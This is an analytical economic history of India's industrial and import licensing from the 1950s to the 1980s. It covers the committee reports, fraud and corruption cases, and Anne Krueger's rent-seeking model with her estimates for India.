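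The Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee worked mainly from official papers. It defined the 20 biggest business houses as those with assets above 35 crore rupees, according to The 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee*. It also looked at more than 50 other large houses and 60 large independent companies.

Many of the committee's figures appear in *An Analysis of Dutt Committee Report on Industrial Licensing* (1969), a pamphlet by an anonymous "special correspondent" who defended private business and thought the report unfair. The pamphlet covers 10,016 licenses.

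| License holder | Licenses | Share of all licenses | Share implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 large houses | 2,387 | 24% | 69% |
| Large independent companies | 417 | 4% | 87% |
| Other companies | 4,377 | 44% | 65% |
| Individuals, partnerships, cooperatives and public bodies | 2,571 | 26% | not given |

The remaining 264 licenses belonged to private companies that the pamphlet did not identify. The large houses implemented slightly more of their licenses than other companies did. The committee concluded that big companies as a group had not received many more licenses than their size would justify. According to the pamphlet, the committee found a significant excess for only a few houses and blamed three for most of the poor implementation. It also accepted that failing to use a license did not prove pre-emption. It found pre-emption in a few cases, where a house held many of the licenses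 for a product without using them while the government refused licenses to other firms.

These counts give a license for a small workshop the same weight as one for a steelworks. The committee's figures on imported machinery are more useful because they measure value. By 1966 the large houses' proposed machinery imports equaled 79 percent of their paid-up share capital in 1958–59, compared with 42 percent for other companies and 39 percent for the large independent ones. The pamphlet objected that the share capital figures were out of date. This would inflate all three percentages, but it does not by itself explain why the large houses' figure was almost twice the others. The large houses may have grown faster than other companies for reasons unrelated to licensing, or because they received the licenses.

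The data on refusals suggest that individuals did worst. The pamphlet gave the large houses 18 percent of refusals, other companies 36 percent and individuals 20 percent, apparently as shares of all refusals. Individuals received only about 4 percent of the licenses. The large houses and other companies had similar ratios of refusals to licenses. Some individuals probably sent in poor applications, but these figures still show the clearest disadvantage for applicants without a company, who were more likely to be newcomers.

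The 1991 Project summarizes the Dutt report differently, as exposing "rampant corruption" and manipulation by the biggest houses. This description relies more on individual cases than on the totals. The committee found houses with several licenses in the same industry, private firms in areas reserved for the state, and companies that used permits for imported machinery to build more capacity than their licenses allowed. Some later asked the government to legalize the extra capacity. According to the pamphlet, the committee found excess capacity more common than pre-emption. The pamphlet also argued that the evidence supported the committee's criticisms in only 11 of the 23 industries it studied, and that smaller companies had benefited from irregular decisions too.

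The committee wrote a second report on allegations against Birla but could not fully investigate many of the cases. The Lok Sabha's *Commission of Inquiry to Go into Lapses and Improprieties* (1969) records a minister's statement on a proposed commission to investigate them further. This commission, the Sarkar Commission, had still not reported as of April 1972.

### The policy of February 1970

The government responded to the Dutt report with the licensing policy of February 1970, which tightened control of the larger houses and relaxed it for smaller firms. The policy relicensed the exempted industries, as the committee had proposed, but its new exemption limit of one crore rupees was closer to Hazari's advice. The committee had wanted to keep the limit at 25 lakh.

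The Estimates Committee recorded several other changes. The government abolished the banned list to make it easier for smaller firms to get licenses. It had also used that list to reserve products for small-scale firms, so it put those products on a separate list with legal force. Firms with fixed assets of up to five crore rupees could add as much as one crore in fixed assets without a license, under certain conditions. Government-backed lenders could now convert their loans to private companies into shares.

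The Dutt Committee had also proposed a temporary ban on new investment in luxury goods and limits on new industry in big cities. The government refused both. It thought a list of luxuries would be extremely difficult to draw up and preferred to tax such goods heavily. It chose to promote regional development by encouraging investment in poorer areas instead of forbidding it in richer ones.

These changes made pre-emption less useful against small competitors, who could now often build without a license, but did much less to help large challengers. If one big house dominated a product, the firm best able to compete with it was often another big house, which now faced more restrictions than before. Hazari had noticed a similar problem with the rule on "new articles", which kept large existing firms from moving into each other's products even when they had suitable plant.

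The larger houses continued to receive some licenses. The Rajya Sabha's *Licences to Business Houses* (1972) records 41 for their companies between July 1971 and February 1972. Of these, 28 were carrying-on-business licenses, which covered existing production, and only 13 were of other kinds, not counting any letters of intent.

### Company offices in Delhi

The official files show who applied and what the committee decided, but not what happened between meetings. An application went to as many as ten authorities and could sit for months at any of them, so a firm benefited from having someone in Delhi to track its papers. A speaker in the Lok Sabha (1969) quoted the Monopolies Inquiry Commission, a government inquiry of 1964–65, on the establishments that businesses kept in the capital and the "contact-men" they paid.

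Large business houses kept liaison offices in New Delhi, which the political scientist Stanley Kochanek described in *Business and Politics in India* (1974). Their staff followed applications through the ministries, collected early news of policy changes and stayed in touch with officials and politicians. Much of this was ordinary office work, but it could also include favors and political donations, which are harder to trace.

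A permanent office suited a business house that applied often. In Hazari's data, Birla made about 90 applications a year. If an office cost a hypothetical two lakh rupees a year, Birla would have paid about 2,200 rupees per application. A firm with a single application would have paid the full two lakh, or tried to manage with letters and train trips.

Rajan (1988), in *Entrepreneurship and Rent Seeking in India*, counted the cost of keeping lobbyists in the capital as a waste of resources, because their work added nothing to output. He also argued that most people had little chance of competing for rents from central government controls and sought government jobs in their own states instead. This fits Kochanek's account, in which mainly established businesses lobbied over licenses.

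### Reliance, Bajaj and Tata

Reliance, then a textile company, obtained a license to make polyester yarn in 1980. In *The Polyester Prince* (1998), a biography of Reliance's founder Dhirubhai Ambani, the journalist Hamish McDonald reported that about 40 firms, including Birla, had applied for the three licenses the government gave out. Ambani spoke openly about how much effort he put into winning over officials. A fairly new company could therefore beat an old business house, but the story does not show whether Reliance won through lobbying, a better proposal or both.

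Licensing both restricted and protected Bajaj Auto, the main scooter maker. The company could not expand freely, and its customers waited years for a scooter, by many accounts up to ten. Its chairman, Rahul Bajaj, often complained about the limits on production. But licensing also restricted other scooter makers, so the company could sell everything it made without much effort to attract buyers. It is hard to say whether it would have earned more in an open market.

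Tata is the usual example of a business group that licensing held back. Gurcharan Das, a former business executive, wrote in *India Unbound* (2000) that the group made 119 proposals for new or larger businesses between 1960 and 1989, and that all of them ended in officials' wastebaskets. But Hazari recorded 94 approvals for the group between 1959 and June 1966 alone, so the 119 cannot be all of Tata's proposals. The figure may cover only failed proposals or only major projects, and the tighter rules after 1970 could account for many of the failures.

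All three firms were successful enough for people to write about them. People who gave up after reading the application form, or who never applied because their industry was on the banned list, left no file, and nobody wrote their histories. Company histories therefore cannot show how many firms licensing prevented from starting, or whether those firms would have done better than the ones that received licenses. They also depend heavily on the memories of founders and managers, who had reason to blame the government for failures and credit themselves for successes.

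### What incumbents wanted in the early 1990s

Big business had mixed feelings about the controls long before 1991. *An Analysis of Dutt Committee Report on Industrial Licensing*, a pamphlet defending big business against the committee, stated that large sections of business tacitly approved of licensing, and accused them of preferring "the crutches of controls to the efficiency of competition". This claim weakened the case for private business, so the author had no obvious reason to invent it, but the pamphlet gave no names or figures.

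When the government abolished most licensing in July 1991, the main business associations welcomed the decision. The biggest business houses had much to gain because they had faced the strictest rules since 1970 and could now expand without asking for permission. They also lost their protection from new domestic firms, but they had the money and experience to compete.

Incumbents worried more about foreign competition than about the end of industrial licensing. In 1993 a group of prominent industrialists, including Rahul Bajaj, met in Bombay to discuss the reforms, and the press named them the "Bombay Club". They asked for a "level playing field" with foreign companies, which could borrow more cheaply abroad and could now own majority stakes in Indian businesses more easily. They wanted the government to open the economy to foreign firms more slowly and to help Indian owners keep control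 of their companies, but they did not ask it to bring back industrial licensing.

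## Import licenses: allocation rules, resale and bribery

A firm that relied on foreign materials and spare parts had to keep applying for import licenses as long as it stayed in production. An import license was easier to turn into cash than an industrial license because it gave the holder the right to scarce goods that other people wanted immediately.

### How the government rationed foreign currency

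The government began to control nearly all uses of foreign currency after the exchange crisis of 1956–57. *Import Control Policy* (Bhagwati and Srinivasan, 1975) describes the system as it stood around 1965, when it was most elaborate.

Every six months the finance ministry estimated how much foreign currency India would have. It deducted debt repayments and embassy costs, and the government normally set aside money for food, fertilizers, petroleum and defense. The rest went to the ministries in charge of state-owned companies, to the Iron and Steel Controller, and to the commerce ministry's economic adviser, who received a lump sum for private industry's materials, components and spare parts. Various offices divided these sums by industry and by firm. A factory could get its steel allocation from one office, its copper from another and everything else from a third. The offices did not routinely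 coordinate.

The Chief Controller of Imports and Exports issued most of the licenses. The main classes were these:

| Class of license | Who received it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Actual user | Firms that would use the goods in their own production | Materials, components and spare parts |
| Established importer | Traders who had imported the goods before | Goods for resale, including consumer goods |
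| Capital goods | Firms building or enlarging a plant | Machinery |
| Export-linked | Exporters in approved schemes | Goods up to a stated share of the value of their exports |

There were smaller classes for newcomers, heavy electrical plant, railway contracts and the government's own State Trading Corporation.

For most applications, a "sponsoring" agency had to certify that the goods were essential, and a "clearing" agency had to confirm that no Indian firm made them. If the typewriter maker from the earlier example needed foreign ball bearings, one official had to certify that it could not make typewriters without them, and another that it could not buy them in India. The sponsor for a small firm was the state government's directorate of industries. For many larger firms, it was the Directorate General of Technical Development, which also advised on industrial licenses.

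The essentiality test did little to set priorities, because every industry could show that it needed its materials. Officials divided the foreign currency according to what seemed fair, usually in proportion to each firm's capacity, workforce or past imports. They still examined every application closely, but often with poor information. The Directorate General listed more than 5,000 firms in 1965, and its figures on their capacity were unreliable.

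The government sharply cut imports of consumer goods, but Indian factories then made many of the same goods from imported materials. Some foreign currency therefore still went to luxuries, although defenders of the licensing system said that it prevented this. Bhagwati and Srinivasan cite an estimate by B. R. Hazari (not the Hazari who reviewed industrial licensing) that 7.6 percent of all imports in 1961–62, and 8.5 percent in 1963–64, supported luxury consumption.

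Another defense of the controls was that small firms would get nothing if they had to bid against large ones. Bhagwati and Srinivasan doubted that the controls helped small firms much, because officials cut small firms' allocations more than those of large, well-connected firms when foreign currency suddenly ran short. They accepted that this did not prove small firms would have done better in an open market.

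### How firms responded to the allocation rules

The economist Anne Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), described three common ways governments allocate import licenses and what firms can do to get more under each. These rules help explain how Indian firms behaved.

Officials often gave manufacturers licenses in proportion to their capacity. Suppose two equal-sized mills share licenses for 100 lakh rupees of foreign yarn a year, and that yarn sells in India for twice its import cost. Each mill gets 50 lakh of yarn and gains 50 lakh by paying the import price instead of the Indian price. If one mill enlarges its plant by half, its share rises from 50 to 60 percent, which is worth another 10 lakh a year. An extension costing 50 lakh would return 20 percent a year, even though the mill already had enough machines for all the yarn it could get. If the other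 mill does the same, each goes back to getting 50 lakh of yarn, and together they have spent 100 lakh on plant without bringing any more yarn into India.

Krueger noted that efficient firms would have the most idle capacity under this rule, because they could earn more from each extra license. In India, industrial licensing limited how far a firm could legally enlarge its plant, so firms probably competed partly by making exaggerated claims, as in many applications for carrying-on-business licenses.

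The fair-share rule also protected weak firms. An efficient mill could not legally outbid a wasteful one for yarn and could not easily get permission to expand. Bhagwati and Srinivasan (1975) argued in *An Overview* that industrial and import licensing together did disproportionately more harm than either would have done alone.

Under Krueger's second rule, which applied to consumer goods, governments gave traders licenses in proportion to their applications. Suppose there are licenses for 100 lakh rupees of watches, the watches sell for twice their import cost, and a trading office costs two lakh a year to run. Traders can profit by opening more offices until there are 50, each importing two lakh of watches and just covering its costs. If ten offices could have handled the whole trade, the other 40 waste 80 lakh a year.

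This rule fits India less well because established importers' quotas depended on past imports, so a new office did not automatically get a share. India still had many small traders. A committee of senior officials under the commerce secretary, P. C. Alexander, collected license counts for the Ministry of Commerce's *Report of the Committee on Import-Export Policies & Procedures* (1978). Established importers received 15.3 percent of the licenses in 1976–77 but only 1.4 percent of their value, so their average license was worth about a tenth of the overall average. Too many traders could explain the small licenses, but the government's two decades of cuts to these traders' imports could explain them just as well.

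Where officials decided case by case, firms could gain by influencing them. Krueger's examples of how to do this were trips to the capital, moving the firm there, paying bribes, and hiring officials' relatives or the officials themselves after they retired. The Delhi offices that large business houses kept to pursue industrial licenses were equally useful for import licenses. Bhagwati and Srinivasan cited the growth in air traffic to Delhi from Bombay and Calcutta as a sign of what firms were spending to gain influence. This is weak evidence, since people had many other reasons to fly to a growing capital.

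Indian officials mostly allocated import licenses by formula but sometimes departed from it. A firm therefore had reason both to enlarge its recorded capacity and to win officials' favor.

### The veto for local producers

The domestic-supply test let Indian producers block competing imports. If an Indian firm made the item, officials refused the import regardless of the local product's price or quality. The buyer had to prove that no Indian firm could supply it.

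The Directorate General's records of Indian suppliers were incomplete, and often did not show exactly what each firm could make or how well. Bhagwati and Srinivasan found that officials also assumed a supplier's goods were available because the supplier existed. If the only Indian maker of a valve had already sold its next year's output, a buyer could still fail the test. Officials occasionally blocked critical imports this way. When several directorates had to clear an item, they did so one after another.

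A firm that planned to make a new product could expect this protection in advance. It only had to tell the Directorate General its capacity and production, and officials would then restrict competing imports. It did not have to show that it could ever make the product at a reasonable cost, so investors had little reason to consider whether India was a sensible place to make it.

The test also favored industries that relied on materials no Indian firm made. They could import these at the official exchange rate plus duty. Industries that bought from Indian suppliers paid prices that import shortages had pushed up. Exporters suffered most, because they had to compete abroad while using expensive or inferior Indian parts. The government later tried to compensate them with export-linked licenses, which led to new kinds of fraud.

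### What a license was worth

An import license is worth the difference between what goods cost to import and what they sell for in India, which economists call the import premium. If dye costs a firm 100 rupees to import, including duty, and sells for 200 rupees in India, the license is worth 100 rupees, or 100 percent of its face value.

An actual user could collect the premium without selling anything illegally, by turning the dye into cloth and charging what customers would pay. Bhagwati and Srinivasan tested this against the possibility that firms added a fixed margin to their costs. When the government devalued the rupee in June 1966, imports became more expensive and premiums on several goods fell sharply, but the prices of finished products did not rise significantly. This suggests that firms had already been charging as much as customers would pay and keeping the premium. Foreign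 aid and a recession later made the evidence harder to interpret, but not in the first three months.

The government could have collected this money itself by raising tariffs or auctioning licenses. It sometimes gave the State Trading Corporation the import trade in a high-premium good, such as caustic soda, but the corporation often charged buyers less than the full premium.

Actual users could not legally sell their licenses or the goods they imported. Officials reasoned that if each allocation reflected a priority, a firm should not transfer it to another industry. They then banned transfers between firms in the same industry as well. These bans led to a black market in licenses and goods, and many people made false claims to get licenses that they wanted only to sell. Some of this illegal trade was useful, since a mill with yarn but no dye could buy dye from a mill that had no yarn.

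Bhagwati and Srinivasan were sure that illegal trade was widespread but could not measure it. They tried comparing India's trade records with those of its trading partners, a standard way to detect false invoices, but this did not work.

### The Santhanam Committee

In 1962 the government appointed a committee under K. Santhanam, a member of Parliament, to review the arrangements for checking corruption in central government (Estimates Committee 1969). The other members were also parliamentarians, apart from two senior officials. The committee's terms of reference excluded corruption among ministers, according to a government summary titled *Santhanam Committee*. The committee reported in 1964, and the government accepted 106 of its 137 recommendations.

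The committee heard witnesses and studied how departments worked. It did not follow a sample of applications or survey importers about what they had paid. Its report is therefore good evidence of what informed people believed about corruption in the early 1960s, but it cannot show what share of licenses involved a bribe.

In the *Report of the Committee on Prevention of Corruption*, Santhanam, Basu and colleagues (1964) blamed corruption on officials' wide discretion, slow and complicated procedures, and a government that had taken on more regulation than it could manage. They described "speed money", which people paid to get a file moving even when they were entitled to what they requested. Bhagwati and Srinivasan described the same practice in import licensing, where files started with junior clerks and often did not move up until someone paid. They thought newcomers and honest applicants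 waited longest because they were less likely to pay.

The committee could not investigate ministers, who had the final say in many licensing decisions, but it did comment on them. Kalhan's *Ensuring absolute integrity on the part of ministers is an indispensable condition* quotes the committee's view that a new tradition of integrity could begin only if ministers set the example.

The committee's best-known estimate is that import licenses were worth 100 to 500 percent of their face value. At the top of this range, goods that cost 100 rupees to import would have sold for 600. That is believable for a few very scarce goods but not as an average, and people who talked about license prices probably had the most profitable licenses in mind. Krueger cited the range but used 75 percent in her own calculation, which she called conservative. Bhagwati and Srinivasan wrote that premiums were often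 close to 100 percent during most of the 1960s, but warned that the enormous number of non-transferable licenses made reliable figures hard to get. The evidence supports a rough estimate of somewhere near 100 percent for an ordinary license.

### The artificial silk scheme

Artificial silk is fabric made from rayon or other man-made fibers, and in the 1950s Indian mills imported much of the yarn. From January 1957 the government gave exporters of the fabric licenses to import yarn worth two-thirds of their export earnings. That August it raised the share to 100 percent for most fabrics other than saris. It also gave some exporters licenses in advance. "Established exporters" qualified through past exports but had to sign a bond or undertaking to export further goods worth at least as much as their imports. The government could collect the bond money if they did not export.

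The scheme made it profitable to overstate the value of exports. Suppose a license is worth its face value, and an exporter invoices 100 rupees of fabric at 150. The exporter gets an extra 50 rupees of import licenses, worth 50 rupees. To make the invoice look genuine, the exporter must bring back foreign currency worth 150 rupees at the official rate, and so buys the missing 50 rupees' worth on the black market for perhaps 70. The bank pays only 50 for it, so the exporter loses 20 rupees on the currency and makes 30 overall.

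The government suspended the scheme in March 1959. The commerce ministry said it had discovered over-invoicing and exports of substandard fabric. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Fiftieth Report* (1966), exporters had by then signed 6,677 bonds committing them to exports worth 8.20 crore rupees, but had exported only 2.91 crore. The ministry neither made them export the remaining 5.29 crore nor collected the 1.51 crore due on their bonds.

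The ministry's secretary argued that the ministry could not enforce the bonds after the scheme ended, because exporters who met their obligations would have earned further import licenses, which it could no longer issue. The committee rejected this argument. The bonds were unconditional, and notes from 1959 indicated that the ministry meant to transfer the obligations to other export schemes; one included a warning against reducing the "sanctity" of the undertakings. The ministry had also been able to enforce bonds against "prospective exporters", who had received advance licenses based on foreign orders and exported nothing. It had collected 19 lakh rupees from them.

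The ministry's main file on the decision had disappeared. Officials noticed in January 1965 but did not search thoroughly until July, when the committee was about to discuss the matter. Nobody had held a proper inquiry into the loss. The finance ministry had no record of anyone consulting it about giving up the money.

The unmet obligations and uncollected bonds are well established, since the figures came from the ministry. The committee did not show that anyone took a bribe to release the exporters or removed the file on purpose. It blamed a "misinterpretation" of orders and asked for an investigation into who was responsible. The full 5.29 crore is an uncertain measure of the loss, because some exporters might have forfeited their bonds instead of exporting.

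One criminal case from the same trade ended in convictions. A man posing as the owner of a mill that did not exist obtained a license for artificial silk, and the company sold the goods without exporting anything. A court fined a director and a manager a total of 3,500 rupees.

### Resale among 54 mills

Cotton mills that exported cloth received licenses to import foreign cotton, and until January 1965 they could use up to a fifth of a license's value for man-made fiber or yarn. A mill could sell imported staple fiber (short fibers for spinning) to another mill if the Textile Commissioner, a government official, approved, but it could not sell imported yarn.

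Between September 1964 and June 1965, one mill bought staple fiber entitlements from 54 others. The commissioner approved sales worth 68 lakh rupees without asking whether the mill could use so much fiber. "No scrutiny was exercised," the commissioner told the Public Accounts Committee. The mill's agent, whom the police had investigated before, had licenses reworded at the counter of the Bombay licensing office to cover yarn as well. The agent then imported nylon yarn, which the rules did not allow.

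The police had opened a corruption case against the official who changed the licenses, and were still investigating the mill when the committee reported. The commissioner's failure to check was admitted, but the alleged collusion and bribery had not yet been proven. The committee suspected that the mill and its agent had made large profits. It recommended printing the conditions of resale on the license.

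Another fraud involved licenses for exporters of tanned hides. Traders bought the licenses from leather merchants and used them to import worthless material at inflated prices. The Public Accounts Committee (1970) put the invoices at about 149 times the assessed value of the goods and the loss of foreign currency at 1.5 crore rupees. The traders presumably wanted the currency more than the goods, since a license let them send money abroad at the official rate and their agents there could keep it for them.

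### The Pondicherry affair

The Pondicherry affair of 1974 drew much more attention than any of these cases because it involved members of Parliament. Traders in Pondicherry, a former French territory, had sought import licenses with a petition that carried the names of 21 members. Almost all of them said they had not signed it. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the national police agency, charged Tulmohan Ram, a member from the ruling Congress party, and several others.

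Opposition members also accused Lalit Narayan Mishra, the former foreign trade minister, of favoring the traders, and demanded a parliamentary inquiry. A bomb killed Mishra in January 1975, before any court had tested the accusation. The petition, the members' denials and the charges were on the public record, but the claims about Mishra remained allegations.

Someone evidently believed that politicians' names would help the traders get licenses. Such a petition could help only when officials or ministers could decide a case on its merits, since it could not change a share they calculated from past imports. The affair does not show how often politicians intervened, because most requests would have involved genuine signatures or a private conversation, leaving nothing for the police to find.

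### Why the case counts do not measure fraud

The commerce ministry gave the Public Accounts Committee a list of 58 export-scheme cases that it had referred to the police between 1957 and 1965. They involved exports worth 88.4 lakh rupees, or 0.07 percent of all exports under the schemes. Investigators had proved cases worth only 21.1 lakh rupees and failed to prove the largest, worth 26.4 lakh.

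The ministry's other figures suggest far more fraud. It estimated that malpractice under the export schemes had cost 8.03 crore rupees in export earnings between 1960 and August 1965, nine times the value of the 58 cases over a shorter period. More than half of this loss came from the trade in *zari*, or metallic thread goods, in 1963. Neither figure seems to include the uncollected artificial silk bonds. The CBI had handled 1,144 cases under the import and export control law since 1957, but that total covered many offenses besides export-scheme fraud.

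Most investigations began with a complaint, often anonymous, or a customs report, and a bribe that satisfied both sides was unlikely to lead to either. Complaints reached the CBI between one and seven years after the offense, when witnesses and papers were hard to find. In 8 of the 58 cases, the firm did not exist. A cooperative society registered in Gurgaon, near Delhi, got licenses worth 1.6 lakh rupees in September 1958, and investigators later reported that it had used a forged registration certificate and sold the goods illegally. The first complaint arrived almost a year after the licenses were issued, and the police report took another three years, by which time official letters to the society were coming back undelivered.

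The counts can also overstate abuse. Of the cases that the ministry referred in 1958, 22 came from Madras, where exporters had described artificial silk as cotton in their shipping papers because the importing country charged less duty on cotton. The police examined the cases in detail and decided against any penalty.

The cases are more useful for showing how fraud worked. Licensing offices accepted documents without checking that a firm existed, relied on customs to confirm the value of exports, and approved resales without asking what the buyer would do with the goods. Penalties could also be light. A convicted offender might be detained until the court rose for the day, fined 200 rupees, and barred from new licenses for six months or a year. Parliament raised the prison terms in 1966.

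None of these inquiries checked a random sample of all licenses, including those that nobody had complained about, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how common fraud was.

### The Alexander Committee

By the late 1970s India had plenty of foreign currency, and the government asked whether it still needed such strict controls. The Alexander Committee began work in November 1977 and finished in three months. It sent out more than 3,000 questionnaires and held open meetings in eight cities. Its members were all senior officials, and one was the Chief Controller of Imports and Exports, who ran the licensing system.

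The Ministry of Commerce committee counted 16 main types of license, each with its own procedures and list of goods. The rules for individual items filled about 240 pages. Among small-scale firms, 88 percent of actual user licenses were for less than one lakh rupees. By a rough estimate, 40 percent of the time officials spent on actual user licenses went to extending or amending old ones.

The committee also questioned what this work achieved. Of 626 restricted items, 252 already had both strict import controls and tariffs above 100 percent, so one of the two was probably unnecessary. Together, the restricted items made up less than 9 percent of imports, and the committee found no clear relationship between how severely the government restricted an item and how much of it India imported. The restrictions may still have had an effect, because the government may have most heavily restricted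 the goods that people most wanted to import.

The committee wanted to keep protecting small and new industries, although its members and the businesses it consulted agreed that protection should not last forever. Its most important proposal was to reverse the "nil policy", under which nobody could import an item that the rule book did not mention. Under the new system, firms could import materials, components and spare parts freely unless the government had listed them as restricted or banned. Officials would have to justify adding an item to the list, whereas previously buyers had to prove they needed it. The committee kept the old principle for consumer goods, which stayed banned unless specifically permitted.

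## Theory and estimates of the rents

Before the 1970s, economists usually treated the gain from holding a scarce license, and the bribes firms paid to get one, as transfers that left the country no poorer. Anne Krueger argued instead that people use up time and resources competing for the gain, and that the country could lose as much this way as the gain was worth. Economists call this dissipation.

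Krueger had studied the Indian car industry in the late 1960s by visiting Hindustan Motors and its parts suppliers. According to an IMF profile (2023), businesses showed her figures from the three sets of books they kept for the taxman, the public and management. In an interview, *Anne Krueger Reflects on 50 Years of Rent-Seeking, Trade, and Economic Development* (Rajagopalan 2024), she recalled learning in graduate school that corruption was only a transfer. She changed her mind after seeing how many people made a living by smuggling parts or declaring false prices when they could have been producing something.

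Krueger's 1974 paper gave rent-seeking its name. The economist Gordon Tullock had published the basic idea in 1967, according to Econlib. Krueger told Rajagopalan that she did not know of Tullock's paper until about 1973, when he sent it to her and accused her of stealing his work.

### Krueger's model

Krueger imagined a small country whose workers can grow food, distribute imports or seek import licenses. Distributors buy some of the food from farmers, sell it abroad and use the proceeds to import consumer goods, while license seekers produce nothing.

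One unit of food buys one unit of imports on the world market, and distributing each unit of imports takes k workers. Customers therefore pay one unit of food for each unit of imports, plus a distribution margin, p. Because land is fixed, each extra farm worker adds less food than the one before. The farm wage, w, equals the amount of food the last worker adds.

Under free trade anyone can become a distributor. The k workers who handle each unit share its margin, p, so each earns p/k. If that is more than the farm wage, people leave farming for distribution until the two incomes are equal. The margin then only covers the cost of labor, so there is no rent.

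If the government limits imports to a quota, M, below the free-trade level, the country needs fewer distributors, so some return to farming and the farm wage falls. Scarcer imports sell at a higher price, which raises the margin. Distributors then earn more than farmers, and each unit of imports carries a rent of p − kw. If nobody can compete for the licenses, the quota has the same effect on production and prices as a tariff that cuts imports by the same amount, except that the license holders get the money instead of the government.

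But the high pay in distribution attracts people from the farms. They travel to the capital, open trading offices that nobody needs or wait for a license, and none of this adds to imports because the quota stays the same. Krueger assumed that people keep coming until average pay in distribution and rent-seeking together equals the farm wage:

w = pM ÷ (needed distributors + rent-seekers)

The model applies whether some people win licenses and others get nothing, or every trading firm employs more staff than it needs. Krueger thought that most people and firms seeking rents combined this with ordinary business rather than specializing in it. Her assumption also means that people do not mind risk, so an even chance of earning 2 or nothing attracts them as much as a certain 1.

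The value of the rents follows in two steps. Total rent is the whole distribution margin minus the cost of the labor that distribution needs, or pM − w × needed distributors. By the equation above, pM equals w × (needed distributors + rent-seekers). Subtracting the cost of the needed distributors leaves:

total rent = w × rent-seekers

The rents equal the value of the labor that people waste seeking them. This loss comes on top of the loss from an equivalent tariff, which also makes people buy fewer imports than they would under free trade.

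In Krueger's model, any workers who leave farming to seek licenses reduce the food supply without increasing imports, however they divide the proceeds. Her equation for pay affects only the size of this loss. The loss equals the whole rent only if workers keep leaving farming to seek licenses until their average pay falls to the farm wage.

### A worked example

Suppose the quota is 100 bales of cloth, the farm wage is 1, and each bale takes half a worker to distribute. A bale costs 1 abroad and sells for 2.1 at home, a distribution margin of 1.1. Distributing it takes 0.5 worth of labor, so the rent is 0.6 per bale, or 60 in total.

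The country needs only 50 workers to distribute 100 bales. If those 50 shared the total margin of 110, each would earn 2.2, more than twice the farm wage of 1. Other people therefore leave the farms to compete for licenses, until 110 people share the margin and average pay falls to 1. The work of the extra 60 people is wasted. On the farms they could have grown 60 units of food, which equals the value of the rents.

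The government could instead have limited imports to 100 bales with a tariff of 0.6. The table compares the two policies, assuming for simplicity that the farm wage and the price of cloth are the same under both.

| | Tariff of 0.6 | Quota with competition for licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Bales imported | 100 | 100 |
| Price per bale | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Workers needed for distribution | 50 | 50 |
| Rent-seekers | 0 | 60 |
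| Government revenue | 60 | 0 |
| Food lost to rent-seeking | 0 | 60 |

In the full model, the rents are slightly larger than the food lost, because the farm wage falls as workers return to the land. If the wage fell steadily from 1 to 0.9, the 60 workers would add about 57 units of food instead of 60.

Some of the model's implications go against standard economic advice. A single importer with a guaranteed right to the trade, a position India's State Trading Corporation sometimes held, can be better than competing importers because it has no rivals to outspend. Banning a product could do less harm than allowing a small quota, if domestic production is not too expensive. When buyers hardly reduce their purchases as the price rises, a tariff does little damage, but a quota causes a large loss because it creates large rents.

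Krueger saw a political dilemma in licensing, because a government that limits who may compete for licenses openly favors a few people, while one that lets everybody compete wastes more resources. She also conjectured, leaving the idea for others to test, that rent-seeking could reinforce itself. People who think that others got rich through influence would distrust markets and support more controls, which would create more rents.

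### The estimate for India in 1964

Krueger added up rough figures for India's rents in 1964 to show that they were large enough to matter. Most of the figures came from the Santhanam Committee's report on corruption and John Monteiro's 1966 book on the same subject.

| Source of rent | Rs million | How Krueger obtained the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 10,271 | 75 percent of the value of all imports in 1964 |
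| Controlled commodities | 3,000 | Monteiro's lowest estimate |
| Railways | 602 | Monteiro's rates for commissions and loading fees, applied to railway spending and traffic |
| Credit | 407 | The gap between the official interest rate and an assumed market rate, applied to bank loans |
| Public investment | 365 | 5 percent of average yearly public investment, from the Santhanam Committee |
| Total | 14,645 | 7.3 percent of national income (Rs 201 billion) |

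The controlled commodities were goods whose price or distribution the government regulated, such as steel, cement, coal, cars, scooters and food. This line also covers foreign currency used for illegal imports. Monteiro also had a much higher estimate, which Krueger's paper gives as 30,000 billion rupees. That would be about 150 times India's national income, so Krueger presumably meant 30,000 million, or ten times the figure she used.

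Most of the railway figure comes from a 20 percent commission on purchases. Krueger estimated one year's purchases at 2,652 million rupees, a fifth of the railways' five-year budget, which gives commissions of 530 million. Unofficial fees for loading freight added about 72 million. For credit, she assumed that interest rates would have had to rise from 6 to at least 8 percent to bring demand for loans down to what the banks could lend. Applying the two-point difference to the 20.3 billion rupees of outstanding loans gives about 406 million.

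Imports make up 70 percent of Krueger's total, so it depends mainly on the 75 percent rate, which she set below the Santhanam Committee's range of 100 to 500 percent. The next table shows how other rates would change the total with everything else held constant.

| Value of import licenses (percent of face value) | Total rents (Rs million) | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11,221 | 5.6% |
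| 75 (Krueger's choice) | 14,645 | 7.3% |
| 100 | 18,069 | 9.0% |
| 500 | 72,847 | 36% |

Taken literally, the committee's range implies rents of 9 to 36 percent of national income. Krueger's 75 percent is probably too low for an ordinary license, but she applied it to every import, including food and defense goods that the government bought. If a third of imports carried no license rent and the rest carried 100 percent, the total would be 6.7 percent of national income. Her estimate of the total is therefore reasonable as a rough measure of the rents she counted, though it could be several percentage points too high or too low.

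Krueger's table excludes industrial licenses because she had no valid basis for estimating their value. She also omitted many smaller controls. Her 7.3 percent estimate therefore does not cover the permits that Birla, Tata and Reliance competed for. Adding industrial licenses would have been difficult even with good data, because a licensed factory also qualified for import licenses, so part of an industrial license's value was already counted in the import line.

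Krueger's evidence for Turkey was much better than the corruption committee's estimate for India, because a colleague had collected prices for about a tenth of Turkey's imports in 1968. These goods cost 547 million lira at the border and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup, she calculated that the licenses were worth 1,404 million lira, more than two and a half times the border value of the goods. For all imports, this implied rents of about 15 percent of national output.

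### Mohammad and Whalley's estimate for 1980–81

A decade later, in *Rent Seeking in India* (1984), Mohammad and Whalley estimated the cost of rent-seeking at 30 to 45 percent of gross national product in 1980–81, four to six times Krueger's percentage. They included controls on foreign trade and on capital, goods and labor markets, and they assumed that the cost of rent-seeking equaled the value of the rents.

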